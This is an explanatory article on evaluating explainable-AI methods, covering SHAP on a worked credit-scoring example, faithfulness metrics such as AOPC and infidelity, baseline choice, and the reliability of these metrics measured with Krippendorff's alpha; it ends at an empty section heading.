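# Judging AI explanations one case at a time or across a population

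## What can be judged about an explanation: one case, a class or a whole model?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model produced a particular output. A large neural network has millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network refused a loan or flagged an X-ray. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a model's output in a form people can understand, such as a few influential words, a heat map over an image, a rule or a similar past case. A clinician can use such an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer can use one to trace an error to a misleading feature. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal.

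A model turns an input into an output, and an instance is one input together with the model's output for it. An explainer is a method that takes a model and an instance and returns an explanation. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to the output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explainer. Most of the explainers explained single predictions, and one in three papers offered no evidence of quality beyond individual examples that looked convincing. Measures of quality have since multiplied. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed a measure and sorted the proposals into 41 groups.

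Some of these measures concern a single explanation, while others concern how explanations relate to one another or what they imply about the whole model. Even a credit score with three features can show how much the results differ.

### One refused applicant, worked by hand

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 2 for each thousand dollars of income, subtracts 3 for each thousand dollars of debt, adds 5 for each year of credit history, and refuses anyone below 550. The average applicant earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has ten years of history, and so scores 590. Ana earns $45,000, owes $30,000 and has two years of history. She scores 510, so the lender refuses her.

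*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an explainer that splits the gap between the average score and Ana's score among her features. Switching the average applicant's income to Ana's lowers the score from 590 to 580. Switching the debt as well lowers it to 550, and switching the history lowers it to 510. Ana's SHAP values are therefore −10 for income, −30 for debt and −40 for history. In a linear model with independent features, the order of the switches makes no difference, and each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. For debt, that is −3 × (30 − 20) = −30.

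Lundberg and Lee give the starting point for the linear case as the model's constant term, which is 500 here. Adding Ana's values to 500 would give 420, which is not her score. The sum is correct only if it starts from the average score. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's general definition and with *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), where the attributions plus the output with no features present must equal the model's output.

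In models where features interact, the order in which they enter does matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a lender's model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but only when they occur together. Whichever of the two enters later gets the whole 4. A SHAP value averages a feature's effect over all orders of entry, so each gets 2.

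The baseline is the set of values that replace Ana's, and it need not be the average applicant. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation of the US credit rules offers two example methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the people who just pass earn $42,000, owe $18,000 and have five years of history.

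| | Points per unit | Ana | All applicants (average) | SHAP value | Just passed (average) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousand) | +2 | 45 | 50 | −10 | 42 | +6 |
| Debt ($ thousand) | −3 | 30 | 20 | −30 | 18 | −36 |
| History (years) | +5 | 2 | 10 | −40 | 5 | −15 |
| Score | | 510 | 590 | −80 | 555 | −45 |

Ana's main reason changes from short history to debt, and her income goes from counting against her to counting in her favour. Both columns are correct. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline close to the pass mark, because a refusal notice should tell people where they fell short of qualifying. The bank procedure they examine, from researchers at Wells Fargo, allows that choice, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

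### Four questions about the same lender

Setting Ana's debt to the average raises her score by 30, exactly as the attribution implies, and the other two features pass the same check, so the explanation is faithful in her case. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does (papers also call it fidelity or correctness), and most tests of it remove features in roughly this way and record how the output changes. US law has a similar requirement. According to the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", though the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give reasons.

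There is nothing to dispute with the linear score, but there is in the model with the joint penalty. Shanklin and colleagues add two independent factors to that model: late payments, worth 3, and recent credit inquiries, worth 2.5. A notice with room for two reasons then names these two, since the interacting factors have only 2 each. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would remove the full 4. An applicant whose credit use the lender had misreported would get no hint to check it. Whether this notice is faithful depends on whether the reader takes it to list the biggest shares of the blame or the corrections that would help most. The general demand for accuracy doesn't settle which reading applies, and in their view the setting has to.

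Stability is how similar the explanation of an input is to the explanation of a slightly altered copy, so judging it takes at least two explanations. If Ana had another $100 of debt, her score would fall by 0.3 and the attribution for debt would move from −30 to −30.3. Explanations of a linear score are automatically stable, but those of a model with a sharp cut-off at $30,000 might not be.

Explanations can be compared within a class, such as refused applicants. Ben earns $25,000, owes $22,000 and has eleven years of history. He scores 539, so the lender refuses him too. Against the average applicant, his SHAP values are −50 for income, −6 for debt and +5 for history. A common way to compare two lists of SHAP values is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For Ana and Ben it is about 0.19, so class-level consistency, the similarity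 between explanations of different inputs in the same class, is low here. This lender refuses people for different reasons, so the low similarity is not a fault in either explanation.

Ana's −30 and Ben's −6 are too few data points to show how much debt matters to the model in general. The usual summary averages the absolute SHAP values for debt across all applicants. It ignores the signs because, in a linear model, the signed values average to exactly zero over the applicants who supplied the baseline. The absolute average still depends on the applicants as well as the model. If every applicant owed exactly $20,000, debt would get zero importance even though its weight in the formula would still be −3.

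### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

A loan officer might well accept "short credit history" as an explanation, since lenders worry about that sort of thing. Their acceptance measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need one.

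They also warn against using people's task performance as a substitute. A system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and would make better decisions, even though the explanations would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

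An odd-looking explanation can also be misjudged, because it may come from a bad explainer or from a good explainer applied to a bad model. Nauta and colleagues point out that people cannot tell which by looking at it. Automated tests avoid human taste, but nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore have to rely on proxies with different assumptions, and their conclusions can differ between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

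Judging one explanation is also different from judging the explainer. An explainer that returns Ana's three numbers for everybody is right about Ana but badly wrong about Ben. A single failure doesn't settle how good an explainer is, either. Because explanations simplify, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explainer to go wrong on some inputs, and they think the steady stream of papers refuting explainers by counter-example is unproductive. They would rather grade faithfulness by degree, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

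### Why averaging is not enough

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that most evaluations "remain instance centric". Instance-centric evaluation scores each explanation by itself, even if it then averages the scores. Population-level evaluation scores a relation among many explanations, or a general claim drawn from them.

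Their own paper contains one measure of each type. To measure fidelity, they mask the five features with the largest SHAP values in a text, record how far the model's probability for its predicted class falls, and average the falls over all texts. To measure consistency, they take pairs of texts with the same label, compute the cosine similarity of the two sets of SHAP values, and average over the pairs. Both procedures produce one number for the whole data set, so they look alike in a results table, but the fall in probability can be measured for a single text, whereas the similarity can only be computed for a pair.

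The example of Ana and Ben shows that faithfulness and similarity can't be worked out from each other. Their SHAP values are exact, so any sensible average of faithfulness is perfect, but the similarity is 0.19. The lazy explainer has a perfect similarity of 1 but is wrong about Ben.

SHAP values depend on a population through the baseline, but a test of whether Ana's values are right for Ana is still a test of one case. The word "global" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Nauta and colleagues use it for an explanation of the whole model, as opposed to a local explanation of a single prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues also use it for the result of aggregating local scores, which may be just an average of single-case tests.

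### Several meanings of "consistency"

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers in this field use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Consistency" alone has at least four meanings.

| What should match | Under what condition | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from repeated runs | Same explainer, model and input | Repeatability |
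| Explanations of different inputs | The inputs share a class | Class-level consistency |
| Predictions for different inputs | The inputs have the same explanation | Explanation-to-prediction consistency |
| Explanations from different models | The models receive the same input | Cross-model agreement |

Repeatability is trivial for a deterministic explainer, but many explainers rely on random sampling because exact SHAP values require an evaluation for every subset of the features. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports five runs of such explainers on the same texts with different random seeds. With 25 to 200 samples per text, the correlation between the rankings of words was only 0.16. Taking more samples improves repeatability but increases the time per text from one second to two minutes.

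Explanation-to-prediction consistency requires inputs with the same explanation to get the same output. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a photograph labelled savannah with the explanation "contains a zebra". Every other photograph with that explanation should also be labelled savannah. SHAP always meets this requirement because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so anyone with Ana's three SHAP values must score 510. Class-level consistency is not guaranteed in this way, as Ben's case shows, so an explainer can be perfectly consistent in one sense and score 0.19 in another.

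"Consistency" has other meanings too. For Lundberg and Lee, it means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper on financial text, introduces consistency as stability under small changes to the input, then measures how much the ranking of features changes when a language model's answers vary from call to call.

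Cross-model agreement is the only sense in which researchers dispute whether the property is desirable. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption in the field that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Nauta and colleagues include a version of this in their definition of consistency, for explainers that look only at inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out of their definition because, they argue, two models can reach the same prediction through different internal processes, so a faithful explainer may have to give different explanations.

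## How do the standard tests score a single explanation, and why do they dominate?

Replacing Ana's debt with the average and watching her score rise by 30 points is a test of faithfulness. Researchers do much the same with words and pixels, but they have no simple formula to check the answer against. The standard metrics for scoring the result are comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and infidelity, and a three-word film review is enough to show how they work.

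### One short review, scored by hand

Suppose a classifier assigns "dull, clumsy film" a 0.95 probability of being a negative review. Deleting words changes that probability as follows.

| Words left in | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| dull, clumsy, film | 0.95 |
| dull, clumsy | 0.95 |
| dull, film | 0.90 |
| clumsy, film | 0.85 |
| dull | 0.90 |
| clumsy | 0.85 |
| film | 0.50 |
| none | 0.50 |

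Either adjective is nearly enough by itself, and "film" makes no difference.

Some explanations consist of a rationale, a set of features that supposedly mattered, with no numbers attached. A feature attribution yields a rationale too if one takes its highest-scoring features. Write s(x) for the model's score for the class it predicts on the full input x, and R for the rationale. Then:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

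Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If the explanation names only "dull", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, which is poor, since higher is better. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is good, since lower is better. If it names both adjectives, comprehensiveness rises to 0.45 and sufficiency falls to 0. "Dull" does matter to this model, so it was a reasonable word to pick, but removing it changes the output little because "clumsy" makes up for its absence. Dembinsky and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of removal tests, since removing a feature may leave the output unchanged only because another feature carries the same information. The fidelity score that Sakib and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it is comprehensiveness for the top five words, with masking instead of deletion.

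Both measures also depend on how long the rationale is. AOPC gets round this by removing features in the order the explanation ranks them and averaging the falls:

AOPC = [sum over k = 0, 1, …, L of s(x) − s(x without the top k features)] / (L + 1)

For the ranking "dull, clumsy, film", the falls are 0, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, so AOPC is 0.25. Swapping the two adjectives gives 0.2375, and putting "film" first and "dull" last gives 0.125. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Samek and colleagues' original version worked on images and filled 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, average each measure over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words or word pieces.

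All of this uses only the order of the features. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, uses the sizes as well. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how far the score will fall when the input changes by some amount I, and it averages the squared errors:

Infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Each word is coded as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. If the perturbation I removes one word, φ · I is that word's attribution. Consider two explanations of the review. The first gives each word the amount the model's output falls when that word alone is deleted, which is 0.10 for "dull", 0.05 for "clumsy" and 0 for "film". The second is SHAP, which gives "dull" 0.25, the average of the 0.40 it adds when it enters first and the 0.10 it adds when it enters after "clumsy". The same calculation gives "clumsy" 0.20 and "film" 0.

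If the tester removes one word at a time, the first explanation predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while SHAP has an infidelity of (0.15² + 0.15² + 0²)/3 = 0.015. If the tester removes both adjectives together, the score falls by 0.45. SHAP predicts this exactly, but the first explanation predicts 0.15 and has an infidelity of 0.09. Which explanation scores better on infidelity therefore depends on which words the tester removes. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC give both explanations the same scores because both rank the words in the same order.

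### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to write all such measures in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faithfulness of e = A over comparisons ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The rule ℓ turns each pair of model scores into a mark for the explanation, and A combines the marks into one number. Eight published measures can be written this way, and five of them give a good idea of the range.

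| Measure | Comparison | Mark | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Fall in score (high is good) | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Fall in score (low is good) | Single comparison |
| AOPC | Input without the top 0, 1, 2, … features | Fall in score (high is good) | Mean |
| Infidelity | Input changed by amounts from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall (low is good) | Mean |
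| Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random set of features set to a baseline | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the set's attributions | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the first choice. Small changes to the second choice can matter a good deal. For example, the prediction gap on important features, one of the eight measures, takes the absolute change in the score, so a feature that lowered the score counts as much as one that raised it. The scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, and would have to be extended to cover tests that retrain the model after removing features.

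Their main result is that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same explanations, pair by pair. The proof is a small model with four on-off features that scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Three candidate explanations then get these results:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
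|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure. A has zero infidelity because it exactly matches how far the score falls when each of the four features is removed alone. C does best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other, so removing either one lowers the score by only 1 or 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19. B does best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone keep 7 of the 20 points, more than the pairs that A and C name. The model behaves reasonably, since switching on a feature never lowers its score. Dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

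The numbers in this example were picked to show that the measures can disagree, so they don't show how often that happens on real models. Because the measures can disagree, calling one explanation "more faithful" than another is incomplete without naming the measure.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures clash because each defines a different quantity, and their rewriting reproduces each measure exactly. Better measurement would therefore not bring the measures together, as it would if they were noisy readings of a single quantity. As with the refusal notice, they trace the clash to how the explanation is interpreted. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. "Dull" is a poor answer in the first sense but a good one in the second.

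That seems right for the measures they cover, but those all score an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would not accept any of the eight as a definition, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival accounts are possible.

### What removal does to the input

Deleting "clumsy" from the review leaves a phrase that a person might write, but a photograph with a third of it blacked out is probably unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's score then drops, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the picture, and the test doesn't show which.

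Nauta and colleagues describe several attempts to avoid this. Some researchers fill the gap with a generative model, and others draw replacement values from the original data. Another group retrains the model on inputs with the features already missing, but that no longer tests the original model. The shape of the removed patch can also reveal the class; for example, a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird.

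The choice of baseline also affects which explainer wins. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested over 15 explainers on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the Deletion score, a close relative of AOPC that replaces the most important pixels first and measures the area under the falling curve, so lower is better. The replacement baselines included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages and shuffles, and versions of the image with some frequencies removed. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially from one baseline to another, so a researcher could favor a particular explainer by choosing a baseline that suited it.

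Picard and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a linear model, and the example of Ana's lender shows why. Setting her features to zero moves her score by 90 points for income (2 × 45), 90 for debt (3 × 30) and 10 for history (5 × 2). Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead moves the score by an average of 1 point for income, 1.5 for debt and 2.5 for history. History goes from last place to first because the effect of zeroing a feature depends on its weight times its value, while the effect of noise depends only on its weight. Picard and colleagues show that, in such a model, four explainers, including Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, reach the best possible Deletion score under the zero baseline. Under added noise, Saliency and SmoothGrad do best. Both rely on the gradient (how fast the score changes with each pixel) without multiplying it by the pixel's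 value.

Picard and colleagues also examined Insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of baseline and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much steadier across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, but the researchers don't take this as a sign of reliability. Images far outside the training distribution produced 80% of the Insertion score, whereas 80% of the Deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Because Insertion starts from such an odd image, it favours whichever explainer gets back to something like the training images in the fewest steps.

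A good baseline would remove information and still leave a normal-looking input. None of the existing baselines they tried did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. Most weren't neutral either, since the model confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was baseline. They propose generating an image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but every model needs its own baseline image.

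Blücher and colleagues had earlier found that the ranking of six explainers varied with the baseline, and they proposed a new measure to fix this. Picard and colleagues report that the measure does not fully solve the problem once they add more explainers and baselines.

A lender can use the pass mark to choose a sensible baseline, but a vision researcher has no comparable reason to replace a pixel with grey rather than black.

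### Do most evaluations look at one case?

Sakib and colleagues assert that most evaluations are instance-centric, but they give no count. The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues makes a rough one possible. They don't sort their 41 groups of measures by the number of explanations a test needs, but they describe each group and give the number of publications that proposed a version of it. Sorting the groups by those descriptions gives this:

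| What the test needs | Groups | References | Best-supported kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 17 | 407 | Comparison with known or human-marked evidence (119) |
| Several explanations, one model | 12 | 84 | Similarity for neighbouring inputs; agreement between explainers (19 each) |
| More than one model | 8 | 32 | Retraining after removing features (10) |
| Debatable | 4 | 25 | Comparison with random explanations (15) |

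A publication counts once for every group it appears in, so the references add up to 548 rather than 362. Some of the one-explanation groups assess a single explanation of the whole model, for example by counting the rules in a rule set, rather than an explanation of a single case.

The claim is false if we count kinds of test, since only 17 of the 41 groups need just one explanation. It looks right if we count references, because those 17 groups have about three-quarters of them. The group of removal tests that includes comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC is the second largest, with 75 references, while infidelity and related tests have 10.

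However, these are proposals, and a measure can be proposed often but rarely used. Nauta and colleagues provide more direct evidence of practice because they list the papers that applied each test, though only from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. About 60 papers compared explanations with what people expected to see, about 40 measured the size of an explanation, and about 30 removed or added features step by step. Only 19 checked whether explanations survive small changes to the input, and only 2 compared models that give the same outputs. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explainer, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. So Sakib and colleagues are probably right about practice, at least for those years.

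The imbalance is larger than the table suggests. Most of the tests that need several explanations still concern one input. They rerun the explainer, change its settings, try a rival explainer or alter the input slightly. Only four of the groups, with six references in total, clearly relate explanations of inputs that have nothing to do with each other. A variant of the neighbourhood test that compares only inputs with the same predicted label comes closest to the same-class similarity that Sakib and colleagues propose.

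### Why single-case tests became the default

Tests that score a single explanation dominate partly because most explainers explain single predictions. A researcher with a new explainer has one input, one output and one list of numbers, so the obvious question is whether the numbers are right.

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct without a true explanation to compare it with, and researchers have tried three ways to get one. The first is to build artificial data in which the right reason is known, such as a set of flower images, described by Nauta and colleagues, where colour alone separates the classes. The model might still have learned something else, so the researcher has to check at least that it is almost perfectly accurate. The second is to apply the explainer to a model simple enough to read, though success there may not carry over to a large network. The third is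 to ask people to mark the relevant parts of an input. This method is popular, accounting for 69 of the 119 references in the largest group, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Tests that remove features need no labels, no second model and no access to the network's internals. Comprehensiveness takes one extra run of the model, and AOPC over 20 features takes 20. Comparing every pair among 1,000 explanations requires producing them all, making 499,500 comparisons and finding some way to match the features of one input to those of another. Dembinsky and colleagues add that tests that retrain or randomise the model can help a researcher choose an explainer, but a practitioner can't use them to judge whether a particular explanation is any good.

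The law can also give lenders a reason to judge explanations one at a time. Since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a US lender that refuses credit has had to send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. For credit scoring systems, the official interpretation of the rules adds that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The duty applies to each refusal, so a lender whose explanations were accurate on average would still have sent some people wrong notices.

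The Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons groups related features into factors, uses a version of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among them, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks the notice that scores highest on faithfulness correlation, a single-case test, provided that the tester weights the comparisons in a particular way and all the notices have the same length.

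There are six ways to replace some but not all of Ana's three factors with those of the average applicant who just passed, and with three factors the weights are equal. Replacing income alone changes her score by −6 points, debt alone by +36 and history alone by +15. Replacing income and debt changes it by +30, income and history by +9, and debt and history by +51. The correlation between the score change and whether a factor is replaced is 0.88 for debt, 0.13 for history and −0.61 for income. If the notice has room for only one reason, it should therefore name debt. The SHAP values rank the three factors in the same order.

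Agreement of this kind doesn't show whether the measure suits the notice. As we saw with the joint penalty, the procedure can miss a factor that is well worth correcting. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss important factors. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The same problem arose with "dull" and "clumsy", and Shanklin and colleagues do not claim to have a rule that handles both kinds of penalty.

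Congress also had a purpose beyond the single applicant. It expected lenders who had to explain their refusals to be less likely to discriminate, which works only if lenders state their real reasons. Yet each notice can be accurate while the refusals fall mostly on one group, and nobody would see that without comparing the cases. In 2026 the consumer finance regulator removed the "effects test" from the credit rules. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even without intent to discriminate. The regulator kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

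## What does an average of single-explanation scores hide?

A researcher who picks an explainer by its average score risks getting individual cases wrong, as does a lender whose reasons are accurate only on average. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of how large that risk can be. They point out that earlier studies had reported only the mean.

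### One classifier and 10,000 photographs

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. It got 86% of the test images right. They then explained its output for all 10,000 test images with four explainers:

- Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the size of the gradient.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.
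- Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.
- DeepSHAP estimates SHAP values.

An edge detector, included for comparison, marks outlines in the photograph without using the classifier. Its maps look much like real explanations but can't reveal anything about the classifier.

They scored every map with AOPC, replacing up to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. They did this once with the most relevant pixels first, where a large fall in the model's score is good, and once with the least relevant first, where a small fall is good. For a second measure, they changed one pixel at a time and correlated the falls in score with the attributions. They used two baselines, the average colour of the data set and random colours, because the choice of baseline affects the results.

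The 95% confidence intervals for the AOPC means were almost too narrow to see on a graph, even though the scores of individual images varied widely. This can happen because a confidence interval for a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval for 10,000 images would reach only 0.004 either side of the mean. Adding more images would narrow the interval further without making the next image's score any easier to predict.

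### Do the images agree on a ranking?

A wide spread might be harmless. Some photographs could be hard for every explainer, and the same explainer might still win each time. To check, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that measures how well several raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explainers by their scores on that image. The formula is:

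α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, 0 means that the rankings are no better than random, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), which applies the same statistic, converts the scores to ranks first, so only the order of the explainers on each image counts. Suppose four images rank three explainers like this:

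| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.25 | 2 | 2.75 |

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the ranks each explainer gets on every pair of images. The 18 squared differences add up to 14, an average of 0.78. The chance level is the same average over every pair of the twelve ranks, pooled across explainers. Those 66 squared differences add up to 96, an average of 1.45. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.78/1.45, or about 0.47.

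That is almost exactly the best result in the whole study. With 100 pixels replaced, the alphas were:

| Measure | Average colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included | Average colour, explainers only | Random colours, explainers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
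| One-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and none of the values here come close to that. Even the 0.48 is inflated by the edge detector, which ranks low on most images when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Among the four real explainers alone, alpha is 0.37 at best.

An explainer can have the best average and still be the wrong choice for the next case. In the small table, explainer A has the best average rank, but B does better on image 4.

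A low alpha doesn't show what caused it. The measure may be noisy, or the explainers may really have different strengths on different photographs. Tomsett and colleagues think the model, the explainer and the measure are too tightly coupled to separate these causes without knowing the true explanations. Either way, the average is a poor guide for someone who needs an explanation of one photograph, but the cause matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to keep the measure.

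### Reversed rankings and easy frogs

Even the ranking by means depended on the set-up. With the most relevant pixels replaced first, gradient-times-input came top under the average-colour baseline and SHAP came top under random colours. With the least relevant replaced first, the order reversed. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector did best, SHAP came third and gradient-times-input came last, even though the edge detector is the only one of these methods that doesn't use the model.

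Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. First, maps that resemble edge detection give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over a patch of sky with another flat colour removes little that the classifier needs. Repainting the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge in place. Second, SHAP and gradient-times-input both produce negative attributions, so "least relevant first" starts with the pixels that supposedly count most strongly against the class rather than the unimportant ones. The model was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so these pixels could have little effect there. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both explainers beat a random order.

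All the scores also depended on the class of the image. Frogs generally scored better than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first. The classifier may lose confidence in frogs faster whichever pixels are removed, which would produce this pattern. That is a guess, since Tomsett and colleagues leave the causes to future work. If it is right, part of the "faithfulness" score reflects the class of the image rather than the quality of the explanation.

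They tested only one model on one task, and they present the results as an illustration that such measures *can* be unreliable. They advise readers to run the same checks on their own models and data.

### Later checks on other models and images

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found much higher alphas with measures that remove nothing. They tile four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and look at where the attributions fall. Precision, for example, is the share of the positive attribution that lands on the target's photographs. They ranked eight explainers by precision on two networks, ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11:

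| Mosaics | Alpha, ResNet50 | Alpha, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Agreement therefore depends on the model and on how easily it can tell the classes apart, so low agreement is not inevitable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) starts from the same idea and proposes changes to how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more reliable.

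Fresz and colleagues are a little generous in concluding that their measures are reliable in most cases. Four of the explainers also produce negative attributions, which allows further measures. Leaving out measures that are just one minus another, five remain, and using them on three data sets gives 15 alphas per network. Eleven of the 15 reach 0.65 for ResNet50, but only four do for VGG11.

A useful measure has to be reliable, but a high alpha doesn't show that it measures the right thing. The highest alpha in the study, 0.98, is for sensitivity (the share of the attribution on the target's photographs that is positive) on the mountain dogs, where the explainers did poorly. An explainer that rarely gives negative scores will get a sensitivity near 1 on any mosaic, whether or not it has found the right dog. One of the four explainers behaves like this, so the alpha is probably high because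 the same explainers avoid negative scores from image to image.

Individual scores varied widely in this study too. On the cats and cars, precision scores were nearly uncorrelated for most pairs of explainers, and the highest correlation was 0.54. One explainer often scored well on a mosaic where another scored poorly. Fresz and colleagues take this to mean that an explainer's performance depends on the particular image, although noise in the measure would also lower the correlations.

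Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined ten measures on three sets of satellite images. Instead of alpha, they used a reliability score from 0 to 1, found by adding noise to the image or the model. A reliable measure's results should stay much the same if the noise is too weak to change the prediction, and should change if the prediction does. The two faithfulness measures, which both remove parts of the image, scored 0.56 and 0.60. The best of the ten, a measure of stability, scored 0.79.

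The removal tests struggled partly because farmland can fill most of an image taken from above, and one field looks much like the next. In one example, removing the top-ranked 10% of pixels left the model 98% confident that the image showed farmland, and removing half still left it 64% confident. A class confined to a small corner loses its evidence almost at once. The test therefore favours explanations of small classes over those of large ones, regardless of their quality, and an average over a whole data set depends on its mix of class sizes. For one of the two measures, removing the least relevant parts first with an average-colour baseline raised reliability to 0.75. The worst combination tested scored 0.58.

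Here too, a reliable measure did not always produce sensible scores. One stability measure had a reliability of 0.68, among the best of the ten, yet random attributions scored highest on it in two of the three data sets.

### Remove and retrain

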